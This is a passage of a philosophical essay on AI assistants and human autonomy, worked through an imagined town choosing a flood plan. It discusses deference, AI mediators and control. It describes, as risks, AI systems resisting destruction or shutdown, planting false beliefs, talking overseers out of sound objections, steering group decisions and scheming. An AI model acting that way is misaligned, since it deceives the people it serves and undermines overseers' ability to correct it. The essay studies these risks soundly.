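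If an assistant can qualify too, it makes less sense to ask whether a goal came from the resident or the assistant. The town's record of goals comes closest to Otto's notebook. The council consciously endorsed "keep the old neighbourhood together", but the system inferred "prefers the cheapest option", so the second entry lacks the last feature, past endorsement. Most of what an assistant writes lacks it as well, because nobody can have already endorsed an answer that has just been written. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for such cases, between what a person intends and what merely extends her mind, and considers the risk to authenticity.

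The extended mind theory is a poor guide to whether a goal is a person's own, because the less a resident questions her assistant's answers, the better the assistant qualifies as part of her mind. An Oversight Committee that has stopped objecting to its AI would therefore count as well integrated with it. Nyholm (2023) distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that only enables them to behave in "artificially intelligent ways". An assistant may be doing only the second for a councillor who reads out its answers at a meeting.

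Gertler, a critic of the extended mind theory, distinguishes the claim that outside devices can take part in a person's thinking from the more contentious claim that her beliefs and desires can lie outside her. The town example relies only on the first claim. The screen that recalculates the totals can be part of a resident's thinking while the cost she enters remains hers. Vazquez Nunez, who has written about how players of the board game Go rely on AI, similarly counts her own notes and flashcards as part of her extended mind but thinks Go programs are meaningfully different.

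The theory would also make heavy demands on developers. Clark and Chalmers point out that a memory still counts as a belief even though a surgeon could tamper with it. But developers actually do update assistants. If the assistant is part of the resident, an overnight update that makes it more cautious about the sea alters her mind without her consent. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the theory implies for a legal right to mental integrity.

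### Tests the town could run

The town can run some checks without deciding which philosopher is right. One, based on the image of the king, is to predict the council's decisions in two ways. Suppose one official predicts twenty votes from priorities that residents wrote down before they used an assistant, and another predicts them from the assistant's recommendations. The fifteen votes on which they agree don't show whose goals the council is following, because a faithful servant and a dominant vizier would both produce them. If the council sided with the assistant on all five of the others, the town has a reason to worry. But residents might have learned something important each time, so somebody should find out what changed their minds. The town can leave the pump schedule out of the test, since nobody minds if the assistant's recommendations predict that.

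Residents can also ask one another to defend a goal with the assistant switched off. *Disputing Autonomy* supports this, since it treats autonomy as a practical matter that people claim, dispute and resolve. If a resident counts each move as a loss of $0.7 million, her neighbours could ask why she doesn't use $0.2 million, and whether she would change the figure if the new site had no school. Unfamiliar questions work best because she can't have rehearsed the answers. A reader of *how go players disempower themselves to ai* describes chess players who memorise long sequences of computer moves and flounder as soon as the game departs from them.

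This test favours articulate people. A man who loves his street but can't say why may have a goal that is more his own than his fluent neighbour's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint, that theories relying too heavily on rational assessment make the autonomous person a cold calculator. A good defence of a goal also isn't strong evidence of where the goal came from. Wakeman's *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* cites research suggesting that people have no introspective access to their own mental processes. The test is more useful for finding goals that people can recite but can't apply.

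The council should also check that its refusals change outcomes, by occasionally rejecting a recommended plan and seeing whether the system returns with a different plan or with the same plan and a better explanation. The child king would pass this test, because the kingdom obeys him when he says no. The test detects a loss of power, but it misses a king who never thinks of refusing. Practice in refusing also helps keep the council able to make decisions. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people should keep their own decision-making institutions because AI systems may at some point hand decisions back.

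The Oversight Committee's position is harder to judge, because the AI may have been right every time. But if the AI can talk members out of almost anything, their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose it persuades them to drop 95% of their mistaken objections and 90% of their sound ones. The fact that they dropped an objection then raises the odds that it was mistaken by only about 6% (0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06). The town could estimate the 90% figure by taking objections that independent experts know to be sound and instructing a copy of the system to argue against them. It should count objections about values separately, because an objection like "I would rather stay" isn't a factual error. If those objections also disappear every time the system explains itself, the decision handoff has probably happened.

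### Swapping the assistant

Comparing assistants from different developers could reveal slanted questions, and it can also show roughly how much of a goal comes from the resident. In the illustrative numbers that follow, two residents each decide how large a loss, in millions of dollars, to count when a household moves, once with assistant X and again some weeks later with assistant Y.

| Loss per household, $ million | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Average |
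|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second resident | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The squared distances of the four answers from the overall average of 0.9 add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.40. If the assistant made no difference, each resident would give her own average both times, and the sum would be 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. Differences between the residents account for 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the variance, and the choice of assistant accounts for the other 10%.

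In this example, the first resident prefers the barrier and the second prefers the wetlands, whichever assistant they use. But the wetlands overtake the barrier at one million, so a third resident who answered 0.9 million with X and 1.1 million with Y would switch from the barrier to the wetlands. In a close vote, a few residents like her could decide the result.

The percentage also depends on how much residents disagree. If the second resident had answered 0.6 and 0.8, switching assistants would still have moved each answer by $0.2 million, but differences between residents would account for only 20% of the variance. The town should therefore look at the size of the shift as well as the percentage.

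This test can't detect a bias that all the assistants share. Suppose both X and Y raise every answer by 0.4. Without that bias, the first resident would have answered 0.1 and 0.3, and the second 0.7 and 0.9. The spread is the same, and the resident still explains 90% of the variance. But the first resident would have preferred Plan B and the second the barrier, so the assistants have changed both votes. Developers who train on similar data could easily produce such a bias. Some residents could discuss the same facts with a human facilitator for comparison, although the facilitator may be biased too.

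People also change their minds for good reasons. Perhaps Y mentioned the old neighbourhood and X didn't, and the first resident went from 0.5 to 0.7 because of a fact she was glad to learn. The calculation can't distinguish this from the effect of manipulative wording. To separate the two, the town could have half the residents start with X and half with Y, then give everyone all the facts that either assistant mentioned and ask for a final figure. If the two groups now give similar answers, the earlier difference probably came from information. If a gap remains, the town can show residents the logs and ask Christman's question, whether they would have resisted had they noticed what the assistant was doing.

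## From one person's understanding to a public decision

A town has to settle on one flood plan for everyone, but no resident needs to understand all of it. The engineer can know how marshes weaken waves, the treasurer how the town would repay a loan, and the families in the old neighbourhood what a move would break up. Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a group's capacity to work this way. Members know different things, but they can find and combine what the others know, examine their disagreements without having to reach consensus, and renew the capacity when the evidence or the membership changes.

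Renewal is easy to neglect. Suppose the plan depends on five kinds of expertise, each held by a different person, and each person has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all five stay through the year is only 59%. If two people hold each kind of expertise, the chance that the town keeps at least one person with each kind rises to 95%.

Everyone else needs some understanding too, though less. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay imagining a good future with superintelligent AI, describes a chief executive who can't follow her company's research. Her AI assistant spends the night working out how to explain what the research will do to things she recognises and which decisions are hers to make. A resident similarly needs to know how each plan affects what she cares about, which predictions people dispute, and whom to ask.

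Distributed understanding can also become an excuse for nobody to understand. The council may rely on the engineer, who relies on a consultant, who relies on the AI system, so everyone can name someone who supposedly understands the barrier, but no person does. Heidari and Mohseni credit Boyd with the warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore require that the human members collectively understand the parts.

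Heidari and Mohseni see relying on a human expert as different from relying on an AI, because someone in the community still understands the subject and others can question that person. The town could test whether it has such a person by following referrals until someone can answer an unfamiliar question about the barrier without asking the AI.

### Pooling knowledge

A group can include the right people and still fail to combine what they know. The engineer may know that marshes fail in two-day storms, while a fisherman knows that storms have been lasting longer. These facts are alarming only when someone puts them together.

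Psychologists study how groups pool information with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member gets different facts and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used one in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least engaged members. But neither AI nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the final choice, so sharing more facts apparently wasn't enough for groups to choose better.

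*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making (2026)* suggests that a group can also succeed if one member sees the answer and the others listen. In this experiment with 414 people, an AI that facilitated the whole group's discussion brought out the most information about the best candidate. AI help for individual members brought out less, but nearly every group with that help chose the best candidate if at least one member had enough information to prefer that candidate.

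Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people more time. Organisers select members at random to reflect the population, and experts usually testify before the members deliberate. Ireland has used such assemblies, and *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes one in Switzerland in which 100 people considered health costs. But studies have found that assemblies can make decisions better or worse, and can bring members' opinions together or drive them apart, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

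*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging case, from American kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, patients and others objected to an allocation rule that considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. They asked, for example, whether it was unfair to healthy older people. In a process that took twenty years and many rounds of public consultation, experts produced a new rule that weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The case shows that people without technical training can find what a technical rule leaves out, as the families in the 140 households might, though it doesn't show that the patients mastered the statistics.

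### A machine that drafts the group's statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a much faster mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members then rank the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts and selects again.

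Suppose five residents discuss the flood plans and the model drafts three statements. The first backs the barrier, the second backs moving everyone together, and the third says the neighbourhood must stay together whatever the town builds.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Barrier | Neighbourhood | Move together |
| 2 | Move together | Neighbourhood | Barrier |
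| 1 | Neighbourhood | Barrier | Move together |

Although only one resident ranks the neighbourhood statement first, it beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins under the machine's voting rule. The residents have found something they can agree on but still haven't chosen a plan.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more when the researchers adjusted for length.

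Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, they ranked the machine's revisions higher when it had their criticisms than when it didn't. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the statements rose from 0.29 to 0.36 after revision.

Groups also became less divided. In the first set, the share of groups that agreed unanimously on which side to take rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped. The mediator may not have needed to be a machine, though, since views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

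Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, in three one-hour sessions without expert testimony. Opinions moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts, although a test on so few groups could miss a modest effect.

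### Help for the group, or its conclusion?

The mediator helps members find what several different opinions have in common, which they do badly alone. It also writes the text they approve. As with Loom, people choose among options that a model has generated, but here another model has already narrowed them down. Members can criticise the winning option, but they never see most of the others.

Approval also doesn't show that the group understands the issue. The machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible (2024)* notes that it doesn't inform participants either. If none of the five residents knows that marshes fail in long storms, they can all endorse a clear and balanced statement in favour of the wetlands.

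Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a good answer when the statement does so, but searching for high approval can favour statements that leave out what divides people, which a council may need to know.

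Later experiments with live discussion are more concerning. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though groups already agreed so much that there was little room to improve. Most people preferred having a facilitator, often because it made them feel included. Yet they did not participate more equally with one, and they wrote slightly fewer messages.

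The facilitators also changed where the money went. In the second study, one of them lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. This was probably because facilitators repeated the divisions that members had proposed, which made unusual proposals more prominent. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs replication. If it holds up, a facilitator can steer a group merely by summarising what its members have said.

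AI systems may also join a discussion as ordinary members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups (2026)* found that a small proportion of AI agents can speed up agreement without changing what the group agrees on, and recommends keeping the proportion low where people want their shared norms to remain their own. It warns that an outsider may be unable to tell a consensus reached with AI agents from one that people reached alone.

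The town could keep more of the authorship by letting any resident enter their own statement in the election. It could also publish the losing statements and show residents how the machine predicted they would vote, so that they can correct the predictions, as Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest. Before adopting a statement, members could try to explain what it leaves out. If they can't, they would be approving a text without understanding the disagreement behind it.

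A group's statement is harder to check when the group is larger, because nobody can compare it with a thousand opinions. The same 2026 paper proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect each level. But suppose 100 people hold a minority view and one of them sits at each table. If every table drops views held by only one member, this view disappears in the first round. It would have survived that round if the 100 people had filled ten tables. Organisers should therefore pass dissenting views to the next round along with the statements.

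### When only some people have good assistants

Suppose 20 of 100 residents have assistants that help them each write five well-argued amendments to the flood plan in the time their neighbours need for one. If everyone spends the same amount of time, those 20 will write 100 of the 180 amendments. Each resident still has one vote, but a fifth of them will have written more than half of the amendments everyone votes on. Expensive implants or genetic selection could widen the gap further.

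Specialists also know more than their neighbours, and distributed understanding depends on them. But the town can question its engineer about surges without letting her decide what a neighbourhood is worth, whereas a resident with a better assistant gains an advantage in every argument, including those about values.

Tools that everyone can use may still serve some people better than others. *Habermolt (2026)* points out that AI mediators don't reduce the time people spend reading and writing, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy (2026)* found that language models predicted preferences more accurately for people who described themselves as younger, liberal or more educated. If an older resident's representative misjudged her views, she would lose influence even though her representative had the same single vote as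 every other.

A randomly selected assembly reduces the problem if the town pays members for their time and gives them all the same help. Limiting how many amendments each person may submit could also help. The assistant would need to work as well for a retired fisherman who writes in dialect as for other members, and the town should test this before relying on the assistant.

### An AI objective that counts human power

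AI developers could try to give the system an objective that discourages such inequality. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes one that rewards an AI system for preserving and spreading people's power to reach their goals. The system uses a model of human behaviour to estimate whether each person could reach each of a wide range of possible goals, so it doesn't need information about what anyone currently wants.

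For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person reaches it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Squaring C, which is Heitzig and Potham's suggested choice, favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, a resident who can certainly reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. One who is sure of one goal and has an even chance of reaching each of seven others has only log₂ 2.75, or about 1.5 bits.

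The next formula combines everyone's power at one time:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. The example below sets ξ to 1 and compares two ways of helping two residents.

| | First resident's bits | Second resident's bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Help only the first | 6 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Help both | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |

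One extra bit for each resident raises P more than four extra bits for the first. No gain for the first resident alone could raise P to 2. If her new power let her block the second resident's plans, the second would lose bits and P would fall.

The protection is limited because, with ξ at 1, large enough gains for two other people can outweigh taking away one person's last choice. To rule this out when 1,000 others each start with one bit, ξ would have to be about 10. Choosing ξ is a value judgment that somebody has to make.

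Finally, the system looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Here Pₜ is the value of P at time t, and E averages over possible futures. The discount γ gives later times less weight, η penalises periods in which people have little power, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The system usually picks actions with a high L but does not fully maximise it, because the formula or the system's model of the world may be wrong.

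Heitzig and Potham work out what this would lead an AI system to do in simple mathematical situations. It would offer people a limited number of options, since too many cause mistakes. If β measures how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal, the best number is about e^β − 1. That gives six options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3, so the system would offer more options to someone whom augmentation had made better at choosing. It would also ask for confirmation before irreversible steps and commit in advance to how it will respond to orders.

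Heitzig and Potham also make some less welcome predictions. The system would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested any of this in a realistic setting.

For goal-setting, the metric's main gap is that it measures whether people can reach goals but doesn't measure where the goals came from. It therefore protects people's ability to get goals much better than their ability to set them. For example, an assistant could talk every resident into wanting the barrier without lowering anyone's score, as long as they could still have reached the other goals if they had wanted to.

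### Institutions that no longer need people

Even residents who understand the plans and know what they want need a council that listens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid angering them. Officials can also refuse an order.

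If AI systems take over this work, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying, because companies and governments that keep people involved may lose to competitors that don't. Elections could continue while mattering less and less.

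One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages to AI, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument leaves out the serious opposition that a slide towards catastrophe would provoke. In his view, it includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He thinks people will organise, protest and fight over AI, and may do so before the most capable systems arrive. He compares this with a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail is enough to change what happens.

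The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others, for example when companies that gain from replacing workers use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also think that states with AI-run police and armies might be able to predict and suppress protests and other unrest. But Jedlička has a good point about timing. People may well resist while employers and governments still need them, and the outcome could depend on how early they start. He gives reasons to expect conflict, but no reason to expect that people would win.

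The argument implies that augmenting people's understanding may not be enough. Suppose residents have a 20% chance of finding a serious fault in a flood plan, and the council acts on half of the faults they find. Residents then get 10% of faulty plans corrected. Better tools double their chance of finding a fault to 40%. Meanwhile, a data centre replaces residents as the town's main source of tax, and the council acts on only 10% of the faults they find. Residents now get only 4% of faulty plans corrected, even though they understand the plans better than before.

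Giving citizens more influence would not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because whatever shapes the culture would then shape policy more directly. They suggest combining stronger democratic processes with better forecasting tools, requirements that AI output be understandable to people, and AI delegates that represent people faithfully. An AI system that followed Heitzig and Potham's objective would treat citizens' loss of influence as a loss of power, but a government that no longer needs its citizens has little reason to adopt that objective.

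While the council still needs the residents, those who are gaining understanding should therefore use some of it to secure formal powers. They could ask for the right to force a public vote on any plan that separates households, and for a budget to hire their own engineer. A later council could try to abolish these powers, but it would have to do so openly, and residents would be better prepared to object.

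## When following advice one does not understand is legitimate

Residents who can force a public vote and hire their own engineer will still follow a lot of advice they don't understand. People already do this when a patient takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes without knowing how it works, or when drivers cross the town's bridge although few of them could check the calculations behind it. Nobody thinks these people have stopped running their own lives. If an AI system becomes a better doctor and engineer than any human, following its advice looks no different. Refusing could even look selfish when the worse decision would harm other people.

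### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known version of this argument, which concerns practical authority. Practical authority gives people a reason to do something, as a speed limit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts it with theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. The flood system starts with only theoretical authority, because it makes recommendations and only the council's vote is binding. But if the council lets it order evacuations, or approves everything it recommends, its recommendations work as orders and need a stronger justification.

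According to Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she would comply better with the reasons she already has by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The authority should also base its directives on those reasons, so a mayor should order an evacuation to keep residents alive, not to look decisive.

Raz held that a directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. Suppose a resident judges correctly whether to leave in 60 storms out of 100, and the system does so in 90. If she obeys only when she agrees, she does what she would have done alone, and is right 60 times. To do better, she has to obey when she disagrees. Raz would let her make an exception in a clear case, such as an order to drive down a road she can see is under water.

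Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that people must always act on their own moral assessment, so they may never do something merely because an authority told them to. One reply is that a person can use her judgement to decide when to stop relying on it, as she does when she hands a friend her car keys before drinking.

Raz applied his test separately to each person and each subject. A fisherman who reads the local weather better than the system does would have no duty to follow its advice about storms, although his neighbours might. Raz also set an independence condition, which removes an adviser's authority wherever deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man named Alf to better friendships than he would choose himself, but it would be better for him to choose his own.

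In the flooded town, the pump schedule passes both tests, and so does an evacuation order from a system with a good record. The choice of a flood plan is a harder case, because advice can help a resident act on her reasons only if she has some. The residents who raised the cost of moving a household from $0.5 million to $1.2 million were still working out their reasons.

On Raz's view, people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they often can. They may be unable to tell what would count as acting better on their reasons, or to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Even an authority's good record may show only that it is beneficial to act *as if* the authority were legitimate.

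Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but a member for whom the choice is an important exercise of her autonomy might. Similarly, most residents lose nothing by deferring on the pump schedule, but they might lose some autonomy by deferring on the old neighbourhood.

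### Why being right doesn't settle who decides

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepted that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denied that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He argued that political power must be justified in a way that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably suspect any group of experts of biases that nobody has identified yet.

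Estlund thought democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure does better than chance. Fairness alone can't explain that authority, since a coin toss would be just as fair. His argument therefore doesn't require residents to run the town's pumps themselves if they would do it badly. If every reasonable resident could accept the system's record with pumps, nobody would have grounds to object to letting it run them. But a resident who suspects that the system undervalues old friendships has grounds to object to letting it choose the flood plan, even if she can't prove the bias.

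Stephen Darwall made a similar objection to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. A client might do much better by following the adviser's instructions, but she wouldn't owe the adviser obedience, and the adviser couldn't demand it. Raz answered that a person can have a duty to follow an authority's directives even if the authority has no right to obedience. He may be right about duties, but his answer concedes most of what the town needs, because residents who ignored good advice would then be foolish but wouldn't have wronged the system or its developer.

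Thomas Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is worse at the job than anyone else they could find, so following their orders slows production. Obeying helps him act on his own reasons better than refusing would, yet it seems perverse to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise its responsibility for changing what other people ought to do. A developer or a council could meet that requirement for an AI system it operates, even if the system couldn't.

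Other critics think the thesis misses what is special about democracy. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that it does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that it can't explain why democratic decisions would be more likely than others to be sound. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, discusses the complaint that he overlooked a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. If there is such a bond, the town's residents could have it with their council, but hardly with a forecasting system that serves two hundred other towns.

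John Danaher extended Estlund's worry to algorithms in a 2016 article on what he called the threat of algocracy. He argued that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can no longer take part in them or follow the reasoning, even if the results improve. He considered keeping algorithms out of such decisions, but that would give up their benefits. He also considered enhancing people's abilities or pairing them with algorithms of their own, but doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value about deciding together. Drugs and stimulation had small effects in later trials, which supports his doubts about enhancement. Pairing looks more promising, but a resident who can't follow the flood system may not be able to follow her own assistant either.

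Danaher's argument could prove too much, since few residents ever followed the treasurer's spreadsheets. Seth Lazar's later work on explanation helps narrow it. He argued that people who use opaque computer systems to exercise power owe an explanation to the whole political community, not only to the individuals a decision affects. On his account, reasonably competent members must be able to tell whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority.

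In the town, this would mean telling residents what the system optimizes for, who configured it, what limits it works under and who can overrule it. They wouldn't need to know how it predicts surges. The council could probably explain all of this at one public meeting. But if the system had inferred the town's priorities from old votes in a form nobody could describe, the council couldn't honestly say what the system optimizes for.

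### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

So far, deference has looked safest on questions of fact. Philosophers disagree about whether people may defer on moral questions too. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that there is something wrong with adopting a moral view just because a reliable person holds it, even if the view is correct. Someone who does this may know that an act is wrong, but she lacks the understanding to explain why or work out what follows in a different case. Hills thought that acting well involves acting for the right reasons, which requires this understanding. In her view, a person can still ask for moral advice, as long as she uses it to think the matter through.

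David Enoch replied in 2014 that insisting on one's own understanding can put other people at risk. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war, and a friend has judged earlier wars better than he has. If he still relies on his own judgement, he is more likely to help wrong other people, who do not benefit from his moral education.

Both arguments apply to a resident who must vote on whether 140 households should move. If a wise adviser tells her that Plan B would wrong them and she can't see why, Enoch has a good case for voting against it, or at least for delaying the vote, because their homes matter more than her understanding. Hills's point still holds for later decisions, since a resident who rejected Plan B on someone's word wouldn't know whether Plan D, which moves the same households together, wrongs them too. She would have to ask again about that plan and every later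 one.

Enoch's argument also requires people to recognise the better moral judge. They can at least argue about a friend's record on past wars, but as Christiano observed, modern societies have no publicly accepted standard for moral expertise. An AI system might score highly on moral questions that people already agree about, but that would be little evidence of how good its answers are on disputed ones.

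Much of what the town has to decide is not a moral question in this sense. When a resident asks herself how much she would mind a wet floor every few winters, there is no independent truth about right and wrong that an adviser could know better than she does. The system might predict her answer, but she still has to live with the consequences.

### Questioning the expert and holding the vote

Heidari and Mohseni give a more practical reason for treating human and artificial experts differently, which is that people can question a human expert and hold that person to account. They contrast this with the philosopher Ortmann's view that people need only establish that an AI system is reliable. They reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge but doesn't provide a community with understanding.

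One objection is that an AI system can explain the marsh at any hour, and more patiently than any engineer. This may weaken the argument about questioning, provided the answers lead somebody to real understanding, but the engineer's accountability is harder to replace. If the barrier fails, the town can dismiss her, and a court can examine what she knew. With an AI system, the town has to pursue the developer, who may not understand the advice either.

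Heidari and Mohseni allow that this could change. If AI systems could one day answer for their scientific claims as researchers do, the scientific community could hardly refuse them membership, and people would have to decide how much of the job of setting direction to share with them. Even then, Heidari and Mohseni would want human checks until people could confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI.

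Their comparison with an election would still hold however much machines improved. Even if the system could predict with certainty that the town would choose Plan C, the choice would get its authority from residents deliberating and voting.

A sceptic might answer that real councils rarely deliberate well, and that an AI system that surveyed every resident could represent them better than the dozen who attend meetings. Heidari and Mohseni accept this about research funding, where scientists and funders now make most choices with little input from the people affected. They welcome AI systems that aggregate preferences and propose agendas, but argue that bad deliberation is a reason to include more people in it.

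That answer seems right for the flood plan. It is less convincing for the hundreds of small choices that residents would rather not vote on, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate those. The election analogy shows that people must make some decisions themselves, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Conditions that have to survive a large gap

These arguments suggest conditions under which a town could legitimately follow advice it doesn't understand. Conditions that work between a patient and a doctor may fail when the adviser is far more capable than everyone it advises.

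People should set the terms of the arrangement, including the subjects it covers and the limits on what the system may do. They can do this however much more the system understands, because setting terms takes authority more than expertise. It matters who proposes the terms. In a story by Lea Brilmayer, recounted in the encyclopedia, the chair of a board proposes a meeting time and the members agree by not objecting, but their silence would mean nothing if a window washer swung in and made the same proposal. Likewise, if an AI system suggests widening its own remit and nobody replies, the silence does not give it permission to proceed.

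Setting *good* terms is much harder across a large gap. Like Conitzer's ants, residents can't forbid a danger they have no concept of. An expiry date helps because the council then has to reconsider the terms every two years, using whatever it has learned since.

The adviser should have a track record that people can check. When decisions are frequent and results come quickly, they can check it without understanding the method. If 300 similar pump schedules in a row have worked, residents can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred fails, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To show that fewer than one in ten thousand fails, they would need about 30,000 successes. The town has only one barrier, so it can't have such a record for barriers, and 300 good pump schedules are little evidence of whether people will be happy living behind a wall.

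A system's track record may not carry over to its next version either. Britain's AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Each major upgrade should therefore start with a smaller role, which expands as the new version proves reliable.

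People who can't check advice can ask several advisers, as long as the advisers are independent of one another. Suppose three systems each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on the wrong answer once in a thousand questions. If half of each system's errors come from training data they share, all three agree on the wrong answer about once in twenty questions, or about fifty times as often.

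People can make AI advisers more likely to be independent by choosing systems trained on different data by different developers who share no financial interest in the answer. They can also test the systems on past cases with known answers and count how often they get the same case wrong. This works even when the systems foresee far more than people do, as long as people can recognise the mistakes afterwards. It doesn't help with errors that every system makes and no human has ever noticed, which is one reason to keep some human experts among the advisers even if their advice is usually worse.

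The town must also be able to take the authority back. David Hume, writing about governments, described a man who was carried onto a ship against his will and can now escape the captain only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that he consents. Similarly, if the town has dismissed its pump operators and nobody else can prevent a flood, its continued use of the system doesn't show that residents accept it.

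This condition becomes harder to meet as the gap between people and the AI system grows, because people give up more when they return to their own methods. The town could keep meeting it by running the pumps without the system for one week every dry season, and by paying for enough operators to do so. As the system becomes more capable, it also matters more that it won't resist being switched off, and a rehearsal in calm weather is only weak evidence of that.

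Finally, people should keep for themselves the questions that depend on their values. This condition depends less on ability than any of the others, because a better forecaster has no greater right to decide what a neighbourhood means to the people in it. But someone has to recognise these questions when they arise, and a capable system could settle many of them while working on something else.

### Greenblatt's plan for deferring on risk

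In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar division for much higher stakes. If AI advances too quickly for people to manage the risks themselves, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He calls this full deference when people trust the systems with everything and could no longer stop them if they turned out to be badly misaligned.

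People would keep control of longer-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The systems would have to remain corrigible, meaning that some group of humans or a human-run institution could still correct them. The systems would also try to keep options open until people had chosen.

Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time for safety work would be much better. He argues for starting with systems only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, roughly at the level of top human experts, because more capable systems would be harder to align and more dangerous if they were scheming. He mostly assumes that other work has dealt with scheming, so the plan addresses systems that mean well but might do badly on questions where nobody can check their answers.

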